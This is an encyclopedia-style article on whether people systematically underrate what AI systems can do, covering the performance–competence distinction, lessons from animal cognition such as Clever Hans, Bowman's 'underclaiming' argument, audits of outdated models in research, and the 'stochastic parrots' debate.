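# Underrating AI: deflationary bias in judgements of what AI systems can do

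## What it means to underrate an AI system

Underrating an AI system means judging it less able than it is, the opposite of overrating it, which means crediting it with abilities it lacks. People made both mistakes about animals and chess programs long before chatbots existed. Some philosophers and AI researchers think underrating AI has now become a habit, and that observers regularly dismiss real abilities as mimicry, memorisation or "autocomplete". Others regard such dismissals as ordinary scientific caution, which they consider especially necessary for machines that produce fluent text.

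Most of the dispute concerns language models. A language model is a very large neural network. Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes such networks as layers of simple nodes that pass activation to one another along weighted links. Developers train the network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word). After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next would have scored higher. After very many repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on ratings or other rewards, so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

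Reasoning models go through a further stage of training. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024), describes this stage as training on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, together with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Such a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and allowing it more steps can let it solve a problem it would otherwise fail. An agent is a model that can also act. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", which is code that calls the model repeatedly, connects it to tools such as a web browser, and feeds the result of each action back to it. How able a system is therefore depends on whether one means the bare model, the model with room to reason, or the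 model in its harness.

As of December 2026, the best AI systems, working as agents, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. But they still guess at facts they do not know, and some do so very often.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance from competence when what a creature does is a poor guide to what it can do. Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. Since it is contentious whether a language model knows anything, Millière and Rathkopf define the terms without referring to knowledge. In their version, performance is how closely behaviour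 matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

Competence and performance do not always match. A student who hasn't learned the material can pass an exam by cheating, and one who has mastered it can panic and fail. A judge can therefore underrate a system either by taking a failure as proof that the ability is missing or by explaining away a success.

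To find out whether a failure reflects a lack of ability or some other obstacle, psychologists remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Firestone gives two cases. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that unsupported things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, they stared measurably longer at the floating one, apparently surprised. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, which could be due to the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, so the low estimate of chimpanzees held up under a fair test.

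A language model may fail a task because of an odd answer format or too little computation, and such obstacles are usually called auxiliary factors. A defender of the system who can always name another obstacle can excuse any failure by saying the system would succeed under ideal conditions. Naming an obstacle should therefore count for little until someone removes it and performance rises.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long given another reason why human experience is a bad guide here. As Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports his argument, a person who manages one sophisticated task can probably manage many others, but we can't infer the same from a machine's success. Brooks means this as a warning against overrating machines, but it is also a reason not to underrate them, because a silly failure in a machine is weaker evidence about the rest of its abilities than the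 same failure would be in a person. Nobody who fails at kindergarten sums is a mathematician, yet Firestone noted in 2020 that machines able to solve college-level problems could fail to add up a row of ones.

### Ability, understanding, consciousness

People often conflate three questions when they argue about AI: what a system can do, whether it understands what it is doing, and whether it is conscious. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues discusses these questions separately, which matters because each depends on different evidence.

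Tests give direct evidence about competence. Whether a system understands depends largely on what "understand" means. If understanding addition means being able to do unfamiliar sums, then it is a matter of competence, and new sums will help to test it. If understanding is something beyond any difference in behaviour, then a system without it can still do everything it did before. Consciousness, meaning whether the system has any experience at all, is even further removed from competence. One can deny that IBM's Deep Blue had understanding or experience and still accept that it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

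Whether someone has underrated an AI system depends only on how they judge what it can do. A person can be certain that language models have no inner life and still rate their abilities correctly. It is a mistake to go straight from "it doesn't really understand" to "so it won't be able to". The second claim may turn out to be a good prediction in a given case, but it needs evidence about performance.

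### When a low judgement is a biased one

A deflationary judgement is a conclusion that an apparent ability of an AI system is really something lesser, such as mimicry. Many of these judgements are true. A deflationary bias is a systematic tendency towards them that the evidence does not support. It differs from both a plain mistake and a high standard.

Suppose a tester tries one badly worded prompt, gets nonsense, and reports that the model cannot translate Latin. That is a mistake, but the same carelessness might have produced a report that was too generous. Now suppose another tester says that a model "can" translate Latin only if it gets at least 999 sentences in 1,000 right, and holds human translators to the same rule. Her ratings will be low, but she has made no error, because she and her critics disagree about what "can" means.

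Bias is a matter of how someone reasons across many cases. Millière and Rathkopf write that to call a pattern of reasoning biased is to say "it lacks adequate justification". They point to an asymmetry as a sign of bias. Psychologists who study people use the distinction between performance and competence to argue both that good performance does not prove competence and that poor performance does not disprove it, while researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to make the first argument. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that these researchers have a respectable motive, which is to avoid anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting non-human things with human qualities on thin evidence. The asymmetry only hints at bias, because it would be justified if language models passed tests for the wrong reasons much more often than they failed them for the wrong reasons. Evidence is needed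 to show whether they do.

A double standard is better evidence of underrating. Buckner discusses critics who deny that neural networks do any "real" learning because a real learner can back up what it has learned with a formal demonstration, as a mathematics student can. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk. Nobody believes that, so the critics are applying the standard only to machines.

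### Two judges with the same number of errors

Suppose a system has 50 of the 100 abilities on a list, and somebody knows this for certain, which never happens in practice. Judge A, who is hard to impress, and judge B, who is easy to impress, both go through the list.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability present, judge credits it (hit) | 30 | 48 |
| Ability present, judge denies it (miss) | 20 | 2 |
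| Ability absent, judge credits it (false alarm) | 2 | 20 |
| Ability absent, judge denies it (correct rejection) | 48 | 30 |

Each judge gets 78 abilities right and 22 wrong. The labels in the table come from signal detection theory, the study of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. The theory separates a judge's skill at telling whether an ability is present from the threshold the judge sets for saying yes. A and B are equally skilled and differ only in their thresholds. The standard measure of skill, d′, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after both are converted into standard-deviation units. It is about 2.0 for both judges.

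Which threshold is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a miss does harm *m* and a false alarm does harm *f*, A's errors do 20*m* + 2*f* of harm in total and B's do 2*m* + 20*f*. A therefore does better when false alarms are more harmful than misses, and B does better when they are less harmful. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, A's total is 102 units and B's is 30. Buckner gives an example from animal life in an earlier paper, *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). A subordinate animal that overlooks a dominant's anger may die, while one that runs away for nothing loses little, so it is better to flee at weak signs.

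Which judge makes more errors also depends on how much the system can do. Judge A misses 40% of the abilities that are present and wrongly credits 4% of those that are absent. If the next system has 90 of the 100 abilities and both judges' error rates stay the same, A makes about 36 errors, nearly all of them misses, and B makes about eight. If it has only 10, A makes about eight errors and B about 36. A threshold that suited weak systems can therefore cause more errors as systems improve, even if the judge doesn't change.

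A may have set a high bar on purpose, knowing that false alarms do harm, so these numbers don't show that A is biased. But other people will be misled if they read A's "no" as "the system cannot do this", because 20 of A's 68 denials, close to three in ten, are false. "Not shown" would have been accurate in all 68 cases.

### What the study of animals supplied

Researchers who study animal behaviour have argued over the same two errors for more than a century, and much of the vocabulary in the AI dispute comes from their debate.

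The standard cautionary tale is that of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that answered questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards, even when his trainer was absent, which was evidence against a hoax. An official study in 1904 concluded that the abilities were genuine, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, the written version of a 2025 lecture. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst was not convinced. In one test, he and the owner, von Osten, each whispered a number in the horse's ear, and Hans had to add the two without anyone present knowing the sum. Hans was right in 3 of 31 tests, according to Pfungst's count, quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020). Pfungst found that questioners stooped very slightly after asking and straightened up when the taps reached the right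 number. Hans started and stopped on those two movements, as the Center for Inquiry (2013) describes. The questioners didn't know they were making them, and Pfungst could not hide his own cues from the horse even when he tried.

The deflationary judgement of Hans was right, and Pfungst justified it by testing a specific rival explanation in an experiment where it and the popular explanation predicted different results. Someone who said that horses are only horses would have reached the same verdict without any evidence for it. Hans did have an unusual ability, though, which was to read human movements too small for humans to notice.

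Ten years before the official study, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had set out a rule, now called Morgan's canon, against attributing an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", a remark quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, though many readers take his canon as a preference for simple explanations. Simplicity can even favour the higher faculty. Because chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, the hypothesis with the fewest evolutionary changes may be the one that gives chimpanzees a humanlike capacity. Buckner distinguishes a strong reading of the canon, on which researchers presume the lower process until someone rules it out, from a weak one, on which they stay agnostic while both explanations fit. These readings correspond to judge A's "absent"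 and "not shown", respectively.

Morgan's canon guards against overrating animals' minds. The primatologist Frans de Waal proposed the name "anthropodenial" for the opposite error, which *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997) defines as blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals or the animal-like characteristics of humans. His main example is Binti Jua, a gorilla at a Chicago zoo who picked up a three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure, patted his back and carried him to a door. Some scientists attributed this to confused maternal instinct, noting that people had raised her and taught her parental skills with a stuffed animal. De Waal replies that if a man rescued a dog, nobody would search his upbringing for evidence that he hadn't really meant to help.

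De Waal's complaint about double standards also applies to machines. The rest of his argument relies on the idea that closely related species that act alike probably have similar mental processes, and a language model has no evolutionary kinship with humans. In a passage quoted in *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It*, de Waal holds that the risk from anthropomorphism grows as a species becomes more distant from humans, and a computer program is very distant by that measure.

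Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" applies more easily to AI, because it describes a mistake about people. It means tying the criteria for an ability to an exaggerated picture of how well humans perform. Buckner's first target was the debate over whether apes can represent what others see or know. The leading sceptic, Daniel Povinelli, required an abstract, all-purpose form of that ability, though he had conceded that humans do not rely on it in most of their everyday dealings with one another. In the later paper, Buckner applies the term to critics of AI who object that neural networks need vastly more examples than a child does, but who count a child's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. Buckner thinks the fair figure might be tens of thousands, counting the successive views of the toy and the replaying of memories in sleep. The estimate is rough and doesn't show that children and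 networks learn alike, but it does show that the human side of the comparison needs measuring too.

### The AI effect and the ELIZA effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016) quotes Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, who observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics would answer "That's not thinking". The name was already in use by May 2002, when Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* applied it to handwriting recognition and similar products, which people decided had never been AI. The column quotes Brooks as saying that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical."

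McCorduck's remark is about critics' verdicts, and Brooks's is about what happens when people learn how a thing works. Neither proves a bias, because people sometimes reclassify a task after learning something about it. Many people had supposed that a machine able to beat a chess champion would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue then did it with a program that, as Buckner points out, its makers would have had to rewrite completely for any other game. People could reasonably conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence, but not that Deep Blue couldn't really play chess. Experiments are needed to determine whether people discount a task because a machine has done it, rather than because they have learned something about the task.

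The opposite tendency, called the ELIZA effect, is to read understanding, feeling or intelligence into a program because it responds as a person might. It is named after ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed in 1966. ELIZA played a psychotherapist, mostly by following simple rules to turn the user's words back into questions, and some early users were convinced that it understood them even after hearing how it worked. Mitchell treats the effect as an unconscious reflex that scientists have too.

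The same person can be subject to both effects, because the ELIZA effect occurs during a conversation and the AI effect usually comes afterwards. People can also underrate a real human mind. At a 2003 contest in which judges exchanged typed messages with hidden people and programs, each of the two human participants seemed like a machine to at least one judge.

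## The case that AI is systematically underrated

The complaint that researchers habitually underrate AI is older than ChatGPT. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), first circulated as *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, Samuel Bowman used the word underclaiming for research writing that implies the best current systems are much less capable than they are. Bowman was then at New York University and worked in natural language processing, which builds and studies software for human language. At the time, companies and journalists often exaggerated what language software could do, and a series of experiments had shown that some celebrated programs failed when testers altered the questions slightly. Bowman welcomed those experiments but complained that many colleagues, reacting against the hype, had started making claims about the technology's limits that no experiment supported.

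### Old failures and new systems

Bowman's first example is a reading test called SQuAD, in which a program answers questions about a passage. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang wrote a simple algorithm that added a misleading sentence to each passage. The additions fooled many of the best programs of the day but not people. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely a program's answers overlap with the correct ones. ReasoNet was the best program that Jia and Liang studied, and other researchers later tested the two newer ones.

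| System | Year | Original test | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years the shortfall from a perfect score roughly halved, from 61 points to 31 on the first altered set and from 50 to 23 on the second. Yet Bowman found well-cited papers from 2020 onwards that used the 2017 result as evidence about the systems of their own time. An award-winning paper by Tal Linzen cited it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". The added sentence still lowered XLNet's score on the first set by 20 points, but it had lowered ReasoNet's by 42, so anyone who knew only the 2017 figure would have thought the problem much worse than it was.

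A subtler version of the mistake arises because analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a major 2021 conference. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, and at another conference later that year it was about two. Bowman grants that good analysis is slow and that researchers can have good reasons to stay with a familiar model. But several newer models worked so much like BERT that researchers could have run the same tests on them with little extra effort.

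A newer model might have produced very different results. In a Winograd test, a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." On one such test BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%. That doesn't prove DeBERTa had common sense, but anyone who took BERT's score as the limit for language models in 2021 was badly wrong about how well they could score. Bowman worries most about people who read a whole literature at once, because they find the successes of the newest systems next to the failures of much older ones and may conclude that the failures discredit the successes.

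### Claims about meaning and tests built from errors

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning relates language to something outside language. Bowman thinks the argument is sound under some common definitions of "meaning". But under those definitions, if a translation program built a rich internal model of the world from text alone, consulted it for every sentence and translated superbly, it would still not have learned meaning. So we can't use the argument to predict how well such a program translates, or does anything else that takes place entirely in text.

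Many people who cited Bender and Koller wrote as if it did. Bowman mentions a paper by Jang and Lukasiewicz that cites them for the claim that nobody can learn meaning from the form of sentences alone, then proposes a new training technique to improve language models. These models would still learn only from the form of sentences, so if the claim holds, the technique cannot help.

A related inference was still common among linguists this year, that language models can't be linguistically competent because, like much cruder programs before them, they are statistical models that learn from strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call this the "String Statistics Strawman" in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to commentaries on their earlier article about language models and linguistics.

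Bowman's last example is a kind of test built from a model's mistakes. The writers try out questions on the model and keep the ones it gets wrong. If a model answers 95 questions in 100 correctly, a test made up of the other five gives it a score of zero, and a very similar model will do almost as badly. Careful human annotators often disagree about what a sentence implies, so a test made up of the items on which one annotator differs from the majority would give her 0% too. Such tests are good for finding weaknesses, but their scores don't measure how often the model fails in general. Bowman found papers that quoted these scores without mentioning how the writers had chosen the questions, including one that concluded that language models ignore negation.

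### Why the errors might run in one direction

These examples show that underclaiming happens, but not that it outweighs overclaiming, because Bowman picked most of them by hand and didn't count cases of overclaiming. He also says that hype is common in research papers, citing a 2018 claim that a translation system had matched humans.

The best reason to expect a systematic error, which he gives in a footnote, is that developers try to make each new model succeed wherever the last one did and to remove its failures. An old success is therefore likely to hold for newer models, while an old failure may well not. If researchers cite both kinds of old result with equal carelessness, readers will underrate current systems, even if nobody involved has anything against AI. The argument doesn't cover old successes that were never real, for instance because the test was flawed, since time doesn't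 correct those.

Bowman proposed that anyone who describes a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it or a model like it. He deliberately proposed no such rule for describing successes.

### The harm Bowman expected

Some researchers play down what AI can do because they want companies to stop using it harmfully, for example to screen job applicants with a biased model. Bowman thinks this backfires. A company that can see its system working well has little reason to listen to people who say it doesn't understand language. The company will then be less likely to believe them when they say, correctly, that the system is biased. This matters most when the company profits from the system and somebody else suffers the harm.

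His other main worry was that underrating AI would leave people unprepared for its effects. In 2021 he expected better language software to disrupt education, medicine and law over the following years or decades, and to make mass surveillance and misinformation more effective. He also took seriously the arguments that highly capable AI could be catastrophic. People can't prepare if they are wrong about what systems can already do, and they won't be persuaded to try if researchers deny that there has been progress.

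Underclaiming can also keep people from benefiting from AI. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) warns that it leads to missed opportunities in public debate, where language models can rewrite official documents in plain language for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities.

### Ordinary career reasons

When Bowman shared a draft of his paper, one reader agreed that the papers he criticised were wrong but doubted that hype had much to do with it. The reader argued that academics underclaim in many fields, including some that get no hype. Researchers who present a new method gain from making existing methods look bad and from appearing to solve a problem that nobody else could. They also cite carelessly, and some keep citing papers after journals have retracted them. Jang and Lukasiewicz fit this account well, because their paper also presents a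 way to improve language software. People trying to dampen excitement about that software would be unlikely to do this.

Another reader gave the example of Delphi, a model built to make moral judgements. Its makers advertised that it was 91% accurate, while the general-purpose model GPT-3 scored 52%, about the level of chance. With better prompting and a few examples to follow, GPT-3 scored about 84%.

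Bowman largely accepted the objection. His previous draft had given a fairly similar account, and he had switched to the more charitable explanation partly to keep the trust of the researchers he was criticising. He also pointed out that much of the field's work now analyses existing models rather than offering new ones, so a wish to promote one's own method can't be the whole explanation.

The statements Bowman quotes are misleading whatever the motive behind them, and they all make existing systems look worse than they are. But the objection weakens the case that these statements reflect a special reluctance to give machines credit. It also suggests that the same papers may overrate new systems, since an author who gains by underrating last year's model also gains by overrating its intended replacement.

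### Do researchers still test old models?

Recent audits show that studies of AI often test models that are already behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models on practical tasks in areas such as medicine, law, education and coding. Where they could, they compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is only about eight points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months earlier. The gap also grew by about four points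 a year.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Most papers don't say when the authors ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date six months before publication. Assuming a year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Authors who record the date may be more careful in other ways, so the gap across the whole literature could be larger.

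Testing an old model would matter less if authors drew conclusions only about that model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general, and this is becoming more common. Authors also omit settings that can change the result. Of 524 full papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether it was on.

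If researchers picked weak models to make AI look bad, the models in papers with negative conclusions should be further behind the frontier than those in papers with positive ones. After adjusting for field, year and journal, Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference, and the models in negative papers were, if anything, slightly closer to the frontier. This supports the view that ordinary academic habits are to blame. Those habits can still lead people to underrate AI, because an outdated failure is more misleading than an outdated success.

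In medicine, the most trusted studies use the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched 11,628 records and calculated the age of the newest model named in each study at publication. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in spring 2026. In randomised trials the median was 21 months, and 62% of the trials that named a model had used a model family that its developer no longer updated. Slow trial procedures don't seem to be the main reason, because trials that used a family still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study, although there were only 22 such trials. A doctor who sensibly gives most weight to randomised trials will therefore tend to get the most outdated picture of what AI can do.

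None of this proves the conclusions wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with better models, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", since a newer model may fail in the same way. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, distinguishes the age of a model from whether a claim is still current. "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" stays true, but "language models score 68%" may be false within months, and a finding about whether patients trust a chatbot may last for years. Claims about what AI can and cannot do are among the quickest to expire. On a test of repairing real software, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, though the testing set-up had also changed.

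Authors could settle the matter by rerunning their tests on a newer model, but few do. Iacono found only three clear cases among 40 studies, which he had chosen for variety and not as a representative sample. Meanwhile, reports of failures keep accumulating. According to the survey *LLLMs* (2025), research on the limitations of large language models made up over 30% of all papers on them by 2025. This gives careless authors many old failures to cite, though it is not in itself a sign of bias, since people who use a technology need to know its faults.

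### Doubting successes more than failures

Underrating could persist even if everyone tested the newest models. Millière and Rathkopf (*Computational Linguistics*, March 2026) attribute it to the asymmetry already mentioned, in which researchers readily doubt a model's successes but seldom its failures. They sympathise with the wish to avoid anthropomorphism, and cite Bender's advice to "resist the urge to be impressed" as an example. But they argue that "fighting one bias by entrenching another won't foster impartiality".

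Giving an AI's successes little weight while taking its failures very seriously is reasonable only if the test is easy to pass by trickery and systems with the ability rarely fail it. Let *h* be the chance that a system with the ability passes, and *f* the chance that a system without it passes. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by *h*/*f*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*). Suppose *f* is 0.6 because trickery often works, and *h* is 0.99. If the system was 50% likely to have the ability before the test, a pass raises that probability only to about 62%, while a failure lowers it to about 2%. But if able systems fail one time in five, so that *h* is 0.8, a failure lowers it only to 33%.

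The sceptic's suspicion about trickery is the same in both cases. A failure is decisive only if we also assume that an able system would hardly ever fail, and Millière and Rathkopf say researchers make this assumption without checking it. They list several reasons able models fail, such as having too little room to compute.

The evidence for the asymmetry itself is weaker, because the article includes no count of cases. Several of the experiments it relies on were run by researchers who suspected that a failed test had hidden an ability, and checked. So the habit can't be universal, and the article doesn't show how common it is.

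### Moving the standard

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, mocked what he called "the religion of Justaism" in a February 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. Its followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" stochastic parrot, and conclude that AI will never take over from humanity. Aaronson objects that this confuses what AI will be able to do with whether it will ever truly think. When a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret and learn, he replied sarcastically that it would then "only seem-to-change" civilisation.

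Aaronson linked Justaism to moving the goalposts. In his account, people considered chess the height of human strategic insight until Deep Blue won, then claimed they had always known it would. They then called Go a far deeper game, until AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. After that, they wanted to see a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aaronson had bet a friend $100 that AI would manage this by 2026, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

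He also made a falsifiable prediction. He said that within years, AI of the current kind, given enough examples of play, will match or beat the best human at any contest that has fairly objective rules and was not designed to tell humans from machines.

By September 2026, Aaronson had lost patience with people who play down what AI has done. He wrote *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) after an OpenAI model had helped to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In it he describes a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest thing, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when it does some further thing. When it does, they say the same again. He suggests imagining how people twenty years ago would have reacted to the news. He says that he, too, was wrong about how important AI would be.

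Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. They say that a hypothesis is dogma and not science if it is revised after every success so that it always predicts failure just beyond it. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that with fair comparisons and without anthropocentric biases, some AI systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

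Aaronson's sceptic is a composite, however, and Aaronson doesn't quote anyone who set a standard, saw AI meet it and then set another. The people who thought chess required real insight may not be the people who later said the same about Go. If so, the group's standard moved even though no member changed their mind. People can also have good reasons to revise a standard, as many did when Deep Blue turned out to be useless at anything except chess. The charge of shifting standards is fair against someone who said in advance what would change their mind and then didn't change it when AI met that standard.

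The charge that people underrate AI is more about their expectations than about their view of its present ability. Someone who says "of course AI can do that" the day after a system first does it is rating that system correctly. If they said a year earlier that AI would never do it, they were underrating a system that did not exist yet.

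## The case that deflation is warranted caution

Many of the people Bowman and Aaronson criticise would say they are strict on purpose. They think people will overrate AI unless they are careful, because fluent text impresses readers, companies spend money to impress them more, and earlier programs passed tests by tricks. They also think overrating does more harm than underrating, since it leads people to hand decisions to systems that can't make them well. If they are right about both, a strict standard for crediting AI with abilities is a sensible correction, like judge A's in the example above.

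### What *Stochastic Parrots* claimed

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021), which is mostly about the harms of building ever larger language models. The paper cites an estimate that one computationally intensive training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. It also argues that huge collections of web text overrepresent the views of privileged groups, that models trained on them repeat stereotypes, and that researchers should collect only as much text as they can document.

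"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes its claims about ability in only a couple of pages. It says that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when a language model does well on tests of understanding, and that the text it produces isn't grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. On this account, a language model haphazardly stitches together pieces of language it has seen, based on how likely they are to go together and without reference to meaning. The word "stochastic" in the title means that chance is involved.

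In the paper, Bender and colleagues accepted that language models had overtaken older systems on a wide range of tests, but complained that the models had cheated. They wrote that language models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", but they didn't list those tasks, so readers can't tell from the paper whether a model will write a program that runs. They also discussed the technology's value for automatic captions, which help deaf people.

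Readers who sympathise with Bender and colleagues' paper have doubts about parts of it. In *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through its central passage line by line. The paper argues that a model can't have communicative intent because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio points out that much of the web consists of people sharing their thoughts with others, although he thinks the data records only the form of their words, not their intent. He finds it hardest to accept the claim that a model's text isn't grounded in any representation of the reader's state of mind, because companies use human ratings to fit the text to an imagined reader.

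The phrase soon became more famous than the argument. A passage quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* says that the phrase caught on particularly among people who wanted to minimise what ChatGPT and similar products could do. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) maintains that the phrase no longer fits, because it described models trained only to predict text, which are nothing like today's.

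That reply works better against some of the paper's claims than others. Developers now also train models with rewards for correct answers, which is directly relevant to how often the answers are correct but doesn't show that a model intends to communicate anything. Salvaggio himself no longer uses the parrot to describe agents, and in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* he prefers "stochastic flocks" for systems in which several models work together.

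### What the authors say now

The researchers who wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper still defend its main concerns, and the phrase is contested enough that two of them, Bender and Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell, who wrote about Clever Hans), published updates about it in 2026. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, Margaret Mitchell judged the paper mostly by its warnings about harm. In VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of 'Stochastic Parrots' remain, say researchers*, she said "we hit on a lot of the things that are happening now". Timnit Gebru added that they had failed to foresee how badly companies would treat the workers who help train and moderate the models.

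Bender also makes strong claims about what language models can do. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

Taken literally, this is false. A random five-digit guess at a sum with a five-digit answer would be right about once in 90,000 attempts, but in an experiment by critics of AI, described below, one model got such sums right nearly every time. Bender may mean that the model has no concern for the truth, so it produces correct answers in the same way as false ones. That is a reasonable warning to anyone who can't check an answer, but it doesn't indicate how often the answer will be right.

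### Fluent text makes readers generous

Bender and colleagues give a specific reason to expect people to overrate AI systems. In conversation, people work out meaning from the words and from their sense of who is speaking, what that person wants and what they both know. They read a letter from a stranger the same way, and they can't easily stop when the text comes from a machine, so the sense that somebody meant something then comes from the reader.

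The ELIZA effect is the obvious evidence for caution, and EPIC's *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* warns that it is dangerous for people to see intent in today's chatbots. Fluency can also affect judgements of competence. Bender and colleagues cite research finding that the fluency of a machine translation affects how adequate readers think it is, and a reader who doesn't know the original language may have no other way to judge. They describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

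This is a good argument about people who judge a system by talking to it, but it is weaker when extended to all judgements of ability. Someone who believes that a chatbot cares about her has overrated its inner life, but may still have an accurate idea of how well it does her tax return. Fluency also matters much less when a program checks the answer to a sum or runs a model's code, because the judge never reads the prose. Finally, the argument implies that people who trust their first impressions will overrate AI, but we can't infer from it which way researchers err after years of being warned about ELIZA.

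### The term "AI" and the companies that sell it

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a 1955 proposal for a summer project because, she says, they needed a label that would appeal to a funder and cover several unrelated problems. Today it covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and write text. She argues that the shared name makes these programs seem like a single thing that can learn to do anything, when each is a separate system built for its own purpose.

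The history of AI gives some support to the view that deflation is warranted caution. Researchers promised too much, and funders cut research budgets after critical official reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973. The resulting slumps became known as AI winters.

But her description fits chess programs better than it fits language models, because the same language model can translate a letter, summarise a report and answer questions about it. *Stochastic Parrots* itself noted in 2021 that developers could adapt these models to new tasks with very few examples or none. A vague name can also make people underrate a system. Someone who has heard that "AI" wrongly rejects job applicants may think less of an unrelated translation program.

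In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object even to everyday wording, such as saying that a chatbot answers questions or makes mistakes, because it risks hiding the limitations that make these systems fundamentally different from human minds. Researchers still need some way to record that a model produced the right number 94 times in 100, and they can call those answers "correct" without implying that the model has a mind.

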